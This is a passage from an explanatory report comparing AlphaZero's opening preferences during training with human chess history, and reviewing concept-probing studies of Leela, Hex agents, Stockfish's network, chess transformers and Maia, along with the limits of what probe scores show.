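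## Did AlphaZero's openings follow the course of human chess history?

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's openings over training with human games recorded since the fifteenth century, and found that the two changed in opposite directions. In the earliest human games, almost everyone opened with the same move, and alternatives became popular slowly. AlphaZero played every first move early in training and later dropped most of them.

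Nenad Tomašev, one of the study's authors, wondered whether chess theory has a "natural" progression. He told Doggers that AlphaZero can serve as a "Petri dish" for the question. Researchers can retrain it many times, but they can't restart human history to see if players would come up with the same openings again.

### The human games

The human games come from ChessBase's Mega Database. The oldest was played in Valencia in 1475. McGrath and colleagues used all 135 games that survive from before 1800, 1,175 games from 1800 to 1850, 9,615 from 1850 to 1900, and roughly 10,000 for each decade after that.

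For the twentieth-century decades before 1970, the researchers chose games at random from those with at least 20 moves. For later decades, they used the games of the players with the highest Elo ratings. The sample therefore shifts from whichever of the oldest games survived to recent games by elite players.

The study compares the moves people played with the probabilities AlphaZero's network assigns to moves before any search. These probabilities come from the policy prior in the starting position, at successive checkpoints from three training runs with different seeds.

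### How many first moves are in use?

White has 20 possible first moves. The two most important here are 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of the king two squares, and 1. d4, which does the same with the pawn in front of the queen. Entropy measures how widely a player spreads the choice among all 20:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of move i, and the result is in bits. Entropy ranges from 0, for a player who always makes the same move, to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, for one who picks each of the 20 moves equally often.

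Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of moves, which is easier to picture than entropy. A player who uses four moves with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ has an entropy of 1.75 bits, or about 3.4 effective moves. The number is below four because two of the moves are rare.

| First-move choices | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
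| AlphaZero after a million steps (average of three seeds) | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The effective number of moves human players chose from almost tripled, while AlphaZero's fell to about a third of what it had been. AlphaZero still ended with about twice as many effective moves as the top players. This was true for each of the three seeds, which finished at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits.

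The entropy for the earliest games is only 0.33 bits, so at most eight of the 135 games can have begun with a move other than the favourite, 1. e4, and the figure depends on those few games. Entropy estimates from small samples also tend to be too low. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, warns that such measures need a correction when sample sizes differ greatly between periods. Here the usual correction would add only about 0.02 bits if four different moves occurred, so chance can't explain the gap between the early games and the modern ones. A biased record might explain part of it, because if a few authors supplied most of the surviving games, the figure reflects their taste more than that of players in general.

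### When AlphaZero settled on its openings

For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's prior over first moves stays roughly uniform. The probabilities of 1. e4 and 1. d4 then rise quickly, at about the time many concepts become readable from the network. According to McGrath and colleagues, the network adopts the two moves over a period of around 30,000 steps, and 1. e4 over just 10,000, or 1% of the training run. Later in training, the prior shifts to clearly favor 1. d4.

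In beginners' books, Black's most common answer to 1. e4 is 1...e5 (the dots mark a move by Black), which puts a black pawn directly in front of White's. White can then challenge that pawn with another pawn, 2. d4, or attack it with a knight, 2. Nf3. The network learned both as reasonable moves, but it dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly as it had adopted it, and 2. Nf3 became standard. Human players also prefer 2. Nf3. The usual objection to 2. d4 is that White's queen comes out early to recapture a pawn, and Black gains time by attacking the queen.

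Black's replies to 1. e4 changed just as fast. In the untrained network, the four classical replies (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) together had 20% of the probability, as expected for four of 20 legal moves. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, their share grew to 80%. The other 16 replies shared the remaining 20%, so the entropy was at most 3.12 bits, equivalent to 8.7 equally likely replies.

AlphaZero therefore arrived at much of standard opening theory, even though it came from the opposite direction. Silver and colleagues reported something similar in 2017. They took the 12 openings that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games and tracked how often each came up in AlphaZero's training games. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played them frequently. It used search to choose its moves in these games, so the result doesn't depend on the prior alone.

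Alberto Chueca, who writes a chess blog, says that AlphaZero abruptly stopped playing the French Defence (1...e6) and also dropped the Caro-Kann (1...c6) after seeming to adopt it. A blog is weak evidence, but the claim is compatible with the later study, because the four replies' combined share could stay at 80% even if these two declined.

The 2017 test also covered only openings popular with human players, so it could show that AlphaZero played them but couldn't identify openings that AlphaZero often played and people ignore. McGrath and colleagues' analysis of the first move avoids this problem by covering all 20 possible moves. Their charts of later moves still have it, because they include only moves that at least one human player had made.

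### Opposite directions from opposite starting points

The two histories move in opposite directions in large part because they start at opposite extremes. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly, so its entropy starts near the maximum and then falls. The human figure starts at 0.33 bits, close to the minimum, so it had little room to fall.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the contrast may arise because the historical data reflect the collective knowledge of relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's data include its "beginner-level" games. People whose games were recorded in 1600 already knew how to play and had learned from others, so we should expect different starting points. The researchers also leave open the possibility that people and neural networks learn in fundamentally different ways.

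Some evidence suggests that individual human players narrow their choices as they improve. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) compares players of different levels by the entropy of the variations (possible continuations) at each point in a game. For beginners, it stays between 6 and 7 throughout. For experts, it starts at around 4 and falls further in the early part of the game. AlphaZero's first-move entropy also falls as it improves, but the two measures differ, so only the direction of change is comparable.

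A fairer comparison would leave out the period when AlphaZero played more or less at random, for example by starting at step 60,000, when the network had learned the basic openings. The published entropies cover only the beginning and end of training, so they don't show whether the prior kept narrowing after that step. The late swing to 1. d4 suggests it did, but the probabilities of less common moves could have grown at the same time.

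### Why did human players branch out?

Human players may have kept opening with 1. e4 for reasons other than not knowing the alternatives. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, describe how players in the Romantic style of the eighteenth century valued winning with flair. Refusing a sacrifice could seem ungentlemanly, and players rarely opened with 1. d4. By the 1927 world championship, slow positional play was in fashion, and almost every game began with the Queen's Gambit Declined, a 1. d4 opening. After the First World War, the "hypermodern" players argued for controlling the centre from a distance, which fits the growing popularity of flexible first moves such as 1. c4 and 1. Nf3.

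Lappo and colleagues also analysed 3.45 million games between strong players from 1971 to 2019. The shares of first moves stayed mostly constant over this period, so most of the widening in human choices must have happened earlier. They suggest that players already understand the first move well, and that a big change would require an innovation that is impossible so early in the game. Later moves still changed a lot. For example, at White's sixth move in the Najdorf, a popular line of the 1...c5 defence, the pawn move h3 was once rare but became a trend, which may have started with elite players.

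First-move entropy doesn't measure how much players know about later opening moves. A community could keep the same mix of first moves for 50 years while learning much more about the next 15 moves. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning*, which covers 150 years of high-level games, finds signs that the opening phase has become longer, possibly because players have collectively learned more about it.

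The history of Go shows that human players don't always use a wider range of openings as they learn. Beheim studied the opening moves in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. New strategies multiplied in the early twentieth century, and many died out during the Cold War. Diversity rose with the number of players up to a point and then fell. It declined recently as the players' network changed from many small groups into a few large ones. The diversity of openings therefore seems to depend partly on who plays whom, not only on how well people understand the game. AlphaZero has no such groups, because a single network plays both sides of every training game.

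### Is AlphaZero really broader than grandmasters?

AlphaZero had 7.3 effective first moves, compared with 3.7 for top players. Random noise in the training games could produce much of this difference, though AlphaZero may also rate some neglected openings more highly than people do.

During self-play, AlphaZero mixes noise into its prior. If the noise makes up a quarter of the mixture, it contributes an average of 1.25% over many games to each of the 20 first moves, however bad the move is. The search spends some of its simulations on these moves, and the network learns to imitate that distribution of simulations. McGrath and colleagues point out that, because of this noise and the random sampling of moves, the final prior gives every first move some probability.

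Giving every move a small probability adds a lot of entropy. Suppose modern grandmasters' 1.87 bits come from just four moves. A player who chose as they do in 84% of games, and played each of 16 other moves in 1% of games, would have an entropy of about 2.86 bits, the same as AlphaZero.

The search should reduce the share of clearly bad moves, so the noise won't carry over in full, but few first moves are clearly bad. A wasted pawn move does White little harm, and 800 simulations may not be enough for the search to distinguish it sharply from a good move. Recomputing the entropy without moves below 2% would show how much these rare moves contribute to AlphaZero's breadth.

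The complete program may well play a narrower range of openings than its prior would. In matches, AlphaZero always plays the move that received the most simulations, whereas in training it samples its early moves at random. Silver and colleagues printed ten example games from their match with Stockfish. AlphaZero had White in eight of them and opened with 1. d4 six times and 1. Nf3 twice, an entropy of 0.81 bits. Eight selected games can't establish its repertoire, but they show how different its play can be from the prior. McGrath and colleagues similarly warn against reading too much into the prior's late preference for 1. d4, because that preference comes from quick games with added randomness.

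The human figure has a different complication because it combines thousands of players. If half of them always open with 1. e4 and the other half always with 1. d4, the group has an entropy of 1 bit, but each player has an entropy of 0. The range of human opening moves could therefore have widened over the centuries because players came to differ more from one another, even if no individual varied their openings more.

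Comparing a single player with a single network makes the final gap larger. The entropy of a group is never lower than the average entropy of its members, so the average top player has at most the group's 1.87 bits, while a single AlphaZero network has 2.86.

Grandmasters have varied repertoires by other measures. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trains chess models to imitate individual grandmasters, sorts their games into 3,627 named openings. A player's most frequent opening with a given colour usually accounts for only 2–5% of the games. However, an opening's name also depends on the opponent's moves. Someone who started every game with 1. e4 would still reach dozens of openings, depending on how Black replied.

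### The Berlin defence: two answers to one question

The network's preferences also differ between training runs. The clearest example is the Ruy Lopez, an old and heavily analysed opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black can challenge the bishop with a pawn (3...a6), long the usual choice, or attack White's central pawn with the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin defence).

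For many years, experts considered the Berlin slightly worse. Then Kramnik used it successfully in the 2000 world championship match in which he took the title from Garry Kasparov, and it became fashionable. Many players now consider the two moves equally good. McGrath and colleagues give the prior for both, along with a less common bishop move, after a million steps in four training runs:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
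|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Seed 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Seed 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two networks strongly prefer the Berlin, and two strongly prefer 3...a6. Andrei Kapishnikov, a lead author of the study, describes the contrast between human and machine first moves in ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know*. The article also concludes from the table that there is no "unique" good chess player. The original AlphaZero seems to have preferred the Berlin. In both example games that Silver and colleagues printed with AlphaZero as Black, Stockfish played the Ruy Lopez and AlphaZero answered with the Berlin's 3...Nf6.

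The preprint uses one of the Berlin runs to show how AlphaZero's path can differ from the human one. That network took up the Berlin quickly, after around 100,000 training steps, whereas people took generations to appreciate it. But the two runs that settled on 3...a6 match the traditional human choice. Someone who had trained only those two networks could have presented the Ruy Lopez as a case where AlphaZero and human tradition agree.

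The table also shows how a population can differ from a single player. Each of the four networks clearly favours one move, but the pool has no clear favourite, like the community of human grandmasters. Pooling the networks gives 49% for the Berlin and 45% for 3...a6. If we count all the remaining moves as one option, the pool has an entropy of 1.30 bits, while the individual networks average about 0.63 bits.

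### What makes a network commit to one move?

McGrath and colleagues argue that the split between runs supports the human view that neither move has a definite advantage. That seems reasonable, but self-play could also turn a small early lead into a firm preference, even for a slightly worse move. A network that plays the Berlin more often trains on more of the positions that follow and learns to play them better, so it then chooses the Berlin even more often. If each new copy of the network increased the odds of choosing one move by 10%, even odds would become roughly 9 to 1 after 23 copies, or 23,000 training steps.

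One test could have each network play both defences against a common opponent. If every network did better with its preferred defence, practice would explain much of the preference. If all four did equally well with both, that would support the human view that the defences are equally good. If all four did better with the same defence, two of them would have come to prefer the weaker one.

Human players have a reason not to commit in this way, because opponents prepare for popular moves and a rare one may surprise them. Lappo and colleagues found signs of this in more than a million games that began with 1. d4. Players chose the reply 1...d5 more often than random copying of the previous year's games would predict when it was rare, and less often when it was common. The deviations were small, at most 1.9 percentage points, but a preference for rare moves can keep several moves in use. In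 self-play, AlphaZero gains nothing from surprise, because its opponent uses the same network.

The training runs share broader features, such as the early rise of familiar first moves, but differ on the Berlin. This suggests that the course of learning is fairly predictable where one move is clearly better, but depends partly on chance where several are about equally good. The same may be true of human chess history. Players would probably have discovered the value of controlling the centre sooner or later, but the Berlin might have become fashionable a century earlier if a different champion had taken it up.

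Four training runs are too few to show how often AlphaZero would choose either defence. With a 2–2 split, the 95% confidence interval for the Berlin's share of runs extends from about 7% to 93%. There is also only one human chess history to compare the runs with.

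## Do other game-playing networks show the same pattern?

Researchers outside DeepMind can't train new probes on AlphaZero, but several groups have run similar tests on other game-playing networks. Some of these networks also learned by self-play, so their human concepts can't have come from human games. Others learned from chess engines' evaluations or from human games, so tests on them can show where in a network concepts become readable, but not whether concepts emerge without human examples.

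### Self-play on a chessboard

Hammersborg and Strümke came closest to repeating the AlphaZero study. They probed 12 checkpoints of a self-play network from Leela, whose volunteer developers publish their networks and checkpoints. The network has almost the same architecture as AlphaZero's, including the 20 residual blocks. The researchers trained L1-penalised probes for eight yes/no concepts, such as check, mate threats, material advantage and attacks on either queen, and again used random labels as a control.

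The plots for Leela show a "striking similarity" to AlphaZero's, though the comparison was made by eye. Leela first develops a strong representation of check, and soon afterwards of threats to both queens.

Leela's checkpoints can't be matched to AlphaZero's training steps because the number of games between checkpoints varies. The eight concepts include none of Stockfish's graded terms, such as imbalance, so the study can't show whether imbalance fades in Leela's later blocks as it does in AlphaZero's.

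In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained two much smaller agents by self-play. One played 25,000 games on a 4×5 board and the other 200,000 games on a 6×6 board. For each of four concepts, they collected 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it from games between training checkpoints. Probes trained on random labels scored about zero.

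In the 4×5 agent, material advantage becomes readable first. Threats to the opponent's queen become readable after about 30 training iterations of 250 games each, and mate threats after about 50. This order resembles AlphaZero's progress from material to king safety. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the early appearance of material to accidental checkmates, which are more likely with extra pieces.

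Check stays only weakly readable in this agent throughout training. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected it to be more readable, because a player in check has few legal moves and a network should need to detect check to predict them. This could also explain why check appears so early in Leela. The 4×5 agent still draws almost all its games against itself, which is the correct result on that board. Apparently, a network can play very well without representing such a basic concept in a form that a sparse linear probe can read.

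In the 6×6 agent, probes can detect both material advantage and mate threats before training. A network with random parameters is very unlikely to compute checkmates, so the mate-threat probe presumably relies on simpler signs, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king. After training, this agent represents queen threats mainly in its first layers and check in its last ones. In AlphaZero, the probe score for check already rises over the early blocks.

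### Nine patterns in Hex

Hex is a test case further from chess. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, one trying to connect the top and bottom of the board and the other the left and right sides. There are no captures or draws. Players have catalogued patterns with provable consequences. The simplest is the *bridge*, in which a player has two pieces with two empty cells between them and can connect the pieces by filling either cell. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect them.

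Lovering and colleagues examined an AlphaZero-style agent that another researcher, Andy Jones, had trained by self-play on a 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 units. The first layer receives the board as a list of cells, so the design doesn't encode which cells are neighbours. Lovering's team tested nine concepts at 21 checkpoints (a table in their supplement lists 20).

| Group | Concepts | Meaning |
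|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Pieces that their owner can always connect |
| Edge | Edge template | A piece that its owner can always connect to the edge |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | In a race along the edge, a bottleneck lets the defender hold out and an escape lets the attacker break through |
| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | Cells that are not worth filling |

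For each concept, they generated 2,500 artificial boards, about 2,000 for training the probes and 500 for testing. Boards without the concept had the same numbers of pieces, but the pieces of the pattern were scattered at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. This test is stricter than sampling positions from human games, where a mate threat usually comes with other signs of an exposed king.

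They also measured selectivity, a probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on a control task. Their control rearranged the cells in the same way on every board. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex.

This control suits the network particularly well. Before training, the first layer's weights for every cell are random, so it treats real and rearranged boards alike on average, and selectivity should be close to zero. Unlike raw accuracy, selectivity therefore excludes most of what a probe could score on an untrained network.

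By the end of training, selectivity was high for most concepts but lower for dead cells, captured cells and ladder patterns. Probes could recognise ladder patterns fairly easily even on rearranged boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders are easy to memorise because they occur only along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements.

### Immediate and distant consequences

Lovering and colleagues tested each concept in two versions. In the short-term version, the pattern is already linked to the player's two edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern has no such links, so it helps the player but doesn't win the game by itself. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the last layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. Smaller agents with two and four layers showed the same tendency.

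Researchers have proposed two explanations for why short-term concepts appear in later layers. These concepts may need more layers because they depend on the whole board, or they may sit near the output because they directly determine the next move.

A third possibility is that the short-term label is nearly the same as "this player is winning". If the pattern is intact, the player's chain is effectively complete, and if its pieces are scattered, the chain is probably broken. The network outputs its estimate of the result after the last layer, so a probe there should do well even if the network doesn't represent the bridge or the crescent separately. Comparing winning boards with and without the pattern would show whether the probe detects the pattern or only the win.

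The chess results partly fit the Hex finding. Lovering and colleagues cite check, which they read as strongest late in AlphaZero's network, and imbalance, which is strongest early. The mate-threat score also fits, since it keeps rising through all 20 blocks. Queen captures fit less well, because they are also immediate but their score rises mostly over the early blocks.

### Positions that only the right move can save

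A probe shows only that a concept can be read from the network, so Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could act on it. They built 100 positions for each concept. In the bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells. The agent wins if it fills the other cell. If it plays elsewhere, it loses, because the opponent's chain is also one move from completion.

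A test of whether an agent understands the bridge must include a threat from the opponent. AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so an agent that is certain to win may play a pointless move first. In one almost finished game, the Hex agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Without the threat, the test would count such delays as failures.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting and ladder concepts to win. It did worse with the negative concepts, still failing about a quarter of the tests, which required it to avoid filling a worthless cell for the rest of the game. It may have learned these concepts better than these results suggest, since a wasted move doesn't affect the result if the game is already won or lost.

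The agent began to improve on the tests about halfway through training. Moves chosen with search improved before moves chosen by the policy network alone, and test results began to improve before probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first and the network then learns them by imitating the search.

However, a search can save a bridge without using the concept of one. It can try different cells until one of them wins, and these tests were designed so that the right reply decides the game. "MCTS uses the concept" may therefore mean only that looking ahead leads to the same move as the concept would. The comparison with probes also depends on the study's threshold for when improvement begins, a 5% rise over the starting value. A network could benefit from a signal too weak to raise a probe's accuracy by that much.

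The tests are also similar in structure, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. In each, the agent must stop an opponent who is about to win, so an agent with a general ability to do that could pass several of the nine tests.

The Hex concepts emerged at similar times, in no obvious order. Even knowledge of the board's geometry came no earlier. The researchers used the first layer's weights to calculate which cells the network treated as neighbours, and these nearly matched the real neighbours only by the 15th of 20 checkpoints. In chess, material became important before king safety, but Hex has no equivalent of material, a simple count that helps even a beginner win.

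### Networks that learned from engine evaluations

Unlike AlphaZero's network, networks of the type Stockfish now uses learn to reproduce evaluations that a chess engine has already calculated with search. Some of those engines relied on hand-written human concepts, so finding such concepts in Stockfish's network is weaker evidence that they emerge on their own than finding them in AlphaZero's.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the network in Stockfish 14.1 using 100,000 positions from a Leela dataset. They compared the network's input with its first hidden layer, using an L2 penalty instead of L1. Probe accuracy was higher at the hidden layer for every concept. It more than quadrupled for "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win, but hardly changed for space.

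Part of the improvement may come from compression. The input has tens of thousands of entries, almost all zero in any one position, so a probe has few nonzero examples of many entries even with 100,000 positions. The first layer combines the entries into far fewer numbers, which makes a linear rule easier to learn. The difference in piece counts probably becomes easier to read from AlphaZero's deeper layers for a similar reason.

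They also used Shapley values to measure how much each hand-written term helps predict the network's evaluation. A term's Shapley value is the average gain in r² from adding it, over all combinations of the other terms. The table compares these values for the network and for Stockfish's hand-written evaluation.

| Term | Network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
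| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

Shapley values add up to the r² of the full model. The values for all 13 terms add up to 1 for the hand-written evaluation, as they should, and to 0.75 for the network. Pálsson and Björnsson, however, write that the terms explain less than half of the variation. With either figure, the network's evaluation differs considerably from the sum of the human terms.

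King safety is the clearest example. Stockfish's formula contributes little, yet the network evaluates attacks on the king better than the formula does. In the positions examined where the network and the hand-written evaluation disagreed about who was clearly better, the hand-written evaluation often overrated a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. A low score for a human formula can therefore mean that the network has a better version of the same idea. This may also apply to AlphaZero's low score for threats.

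The network also recognises forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. Pálsson and Björnsson point out that it has no policy head, so a network can learn such tactics without learning to predict moves. But the evaluations it learned from came from a search that had already looked at the coming moves, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn the same tactics without a search to imitate.

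### How well do probe scores track importance?

Pálsson and Björnsson tested concept probing itself on Stockfish 15.1 in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024). They retrained its network six times, each time leaving out all positions with a particular concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the regular one.

| Concept missing from the training positions | Loss in Elo points |
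|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Linear probes scored almost the same for the bishop pair and the pair of knights in the regular network, although losing the bishop pair concept lowered the Elo rating twice as much. Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. It rose to 0.83 when the researchers instead used the drop in accuracy between the regular and the retrained network, and to 0.92 with a small neural network as the probe.

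With only six concepts, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, and the interval for 0.92 starts at about 0.4. The comparison of bishops and knights is more useful because the two have nearly equal scores but differ greatly in importance.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later blocks. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, which it eventually did almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got better and then worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The information was still there, since the network could reconstruct the queen from those numbers, and a non-linear probe tracked it much better. AlphaZero's blocks have 16,384 numbers each, so compression is less necessary there, but the experiment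 shows that a linear probe's score can fall just because the network has changed how it encodes the information.

### Do concepts survive a shuffled starting position?

The largest network in these studies is the 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves in positions from human games. It plays at grandmaster level without search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests whether six strategic concepts can still be read from this network in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces. Memorised openings are useless in Chess960, but concepts such as the outpost (a secure square deep in enemy territory) still apply.

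The researchers used 1,500 standard positions from an existing test suite and 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled, 40 per concept. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on standard chess. A concept vector here is a sparse direction along which positions with the concept should score higher than those without it.

| Concept | Concept vector: standard | Concept vector: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
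|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

The abstract reports a drop of 10–20% and concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the drop in these figures is between 1 and 12 percentage points. If guessing gives 50%, the concept vectors keep about three quarters of their advantage over chance, which is hard to explain by memorised openings alone.

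The remaining drop could also come from the probes. They were trained on one collection of positions and tested on another with different labellers, so they may have fitted features specific to the first collection. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, which the researchers take as a sign that such positions are harder for the network to interpret, but those probes were trained on far fewer positions. The study reports no comparison with an untrained network or random labels. Running the same probes on an untrained copy would help show how much of the drop depends on what the network learned.

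Probe accuracy changes with depth in a clearly different way than in AlphaZero. It peaks at about 85% in layers 2 to 5 and falls to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, whereas in AlphaZero most concepts level off and only some fade. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations. There may be a simpler explanation for two of the three methods, which read the activations only at the token for the chosen move. By the later layers, that token may mostly hold the information needed to evaluate the move, while descriptions of the board stay elsewhere. Accuracy also fell with the third method, which combines all the tokens, but it was low from the start.

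### Turning up the skill of a frozen network

The Maia networks learned from human games to predict the moves of players at different levels, and they take a rating as an input. Changing the rating changes how well the network plays while its parameters stay fixed, so researchers can study playing strength separately from changes in the parameters. They can't do this by comparing AlphaZero's checkpoints, because training changes both together.

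Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which has eight layers (numbered 0 to 7) with 16 attention heads each. Attention heads are the components that move information between squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. If mₗ is the total change from the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation is:

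depth = Σ l · mₗ / Σ mₗ

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1. The average depth is (6 + 6)/4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average depth rises to (6 + 18)/6 = 4, even though the effect of layer 2 hasn't changed.

Litman collected 500 forks of king and queen by each of four pieces and analysed those that the network preferred at every rating. For all four pieces, the average depth increased at each of the 18 steps from the lowest rating to the highest. The total increase was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. The increase involved much the same mechanism as in the example. One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect, while the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four- to eightfold for knight forks.

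The network's growing confidence in good moves can't explain why computation moves deeper at higher ratings. Blunders became less likely as ratings rose, but the computation for them still moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Longer calculations don't seem to explain the shift either, since it was similar for mates in one, two and three moves.

*Playing Dumb* adds that the concepts stay readable when the rating changes. In Maia-2, an earlier network in the series, probes for 172 yes/no concepts were about 96% accurate after each of its two transformer blocks. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. *Maia-2* (2024), the paper that introduced the network, had found that Stockfish's total score became more readable at higher ratings, but the bishop pair and queen captures did not. The two findings are compatible if the rating affects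 overall judgements more than simple facts about the board.

AlphaZero's early checkpoints play badly and have low probe scores, so they probably lack much of what the later ones encode. Weak play alone wouldn't show that a network lacks a concept, since Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings with nearly all of its concepts intact.

### Agreement by depth and timing

In another Leela network, a self-play transformer with 15 layers, the last three layers appear to add more playing strength than the first twelve, after many concepts have already become readable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* connected the network's output head to each layer in turn and had the resulting players compete. Their ratings were 351 at the input, 993 after the sixth layer, 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 for the complete network, a gain of 766 points over the first twelve layers and 1,151 over the last three. This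 method may exaggerate the difference, because the output head learned to read only the final layer, but the result fits the suggestion that AlphaZero's later blocks mainly select moves.

Of the networks in the table, only those trained by self-play provide evidence on whether concepts emerge without human examples. The Stockfish, transformer and Maia studies examined only fully trained networks, so they have no results on when concepts emerge during training.

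| Network | Learned from | Depth, compared with AlphaZero | Timing, compared with AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 20 blocks | Self-play | Agrees, judging by the plots | Similar plots, with check first; steps can't be matched |
| Chess on 4×5 and 6×6 boards | Self-play | Differs for check, which appears in the last layers on 6×6 | Agrees on 4×5, where material comes before mate threats |
| Hex agent | Self-play | Agrees in part: immediate concepts late, long-term ones in the middle | Differs: concepts emerge together, about halfway through training |
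| Stockfish's network | Engine evaluations | Agrees that scores rise after the input; no later layers probed | None |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | Engine evaluations | Differs: all six concepts fade in later layers | None |
| Maia-2 | Human games | Differs: concepts are equally readable after both blocks | None |
| Maia-3 | Human games | No probes; deeper heads matter more at higher ratings | None |

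## Does a readable concept mean that AlphaZero has it or uses it?

Suppose a probe of block 10 predicts whether White can capture Black's queen with 98% accuracy on a balanced set of positions. The network may still represent something that only resembles the concept, and whatever it represents may not affect its moves. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the probe may have missed information that the network contains. McGrath and colleagues discuss most of these problems in the preprint, where they call a high score "only a proxy of concept encoding".

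### The probe may be reading something else

A *confounder* is a feature that often occurs with the concept, so a probe can succeed by reading the feature instead. For the concept "White can capture the black queen", one candidate is "a white piece attacks the black queen". White can't always capture an attacked queen, because the attacker may be pinned to White's king or White may have to deal with a check first. Suppose such cases make up 4% of the positions where White can't take the queen. A network that tracked only attacks would then be correct on 98% of a balanced set, for a score of 0.96.

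Testing on new positions shows that the probe hasn't just memorised its training positions. It doesn't expose the confounder, because the test positions come from the same human games, where attacks and captures go together just as often. McGrath and colleagues concede that their held-out positions show that any confounder carries over to new positions, not that the network computes the concept.

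Selectivity doesn't help either. Random labels have nothing to do with attacks or captures, so if a probe trained to detect captures reads attacks instead, it will still do well on the real task and badly on the control task, and its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore seems too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property.

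A better test would use positions where the concept and the suspected confounder don't always occur together. If White attacked the queen in every test position but could capture it in only half of them, a probe that detected only attacks would score 0. But researchers have to think of the right confounder before they can design such a test.

Still, a high score limits how much the confounder can differ from the concept. At a score of 0.96, the probe's answer and the concept disagree in only 2% of positions like those tested. A confounder that close to the concept may be good enough for describing how AlphaZero represents ordinary games, but it is less useful for predicting what the network will do in a strange position.

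A lower probe score leaves much more room for the probe to miss parts of a concept. For example, a probe predicts Stockfish's total score with an r² of about 0.75. If material alone accounted for 64% of the variation in that score (an invented figure) and the network represented material perfectly, the probe would have captured only 11 of the remaining 36 percentage points. That is 31% of the variation from everything else in the score, including king safety and mobility. Researchers could measure this share by subtracting the part of the total score that material predicts and probing for the rest.

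### A low score may come from the probe

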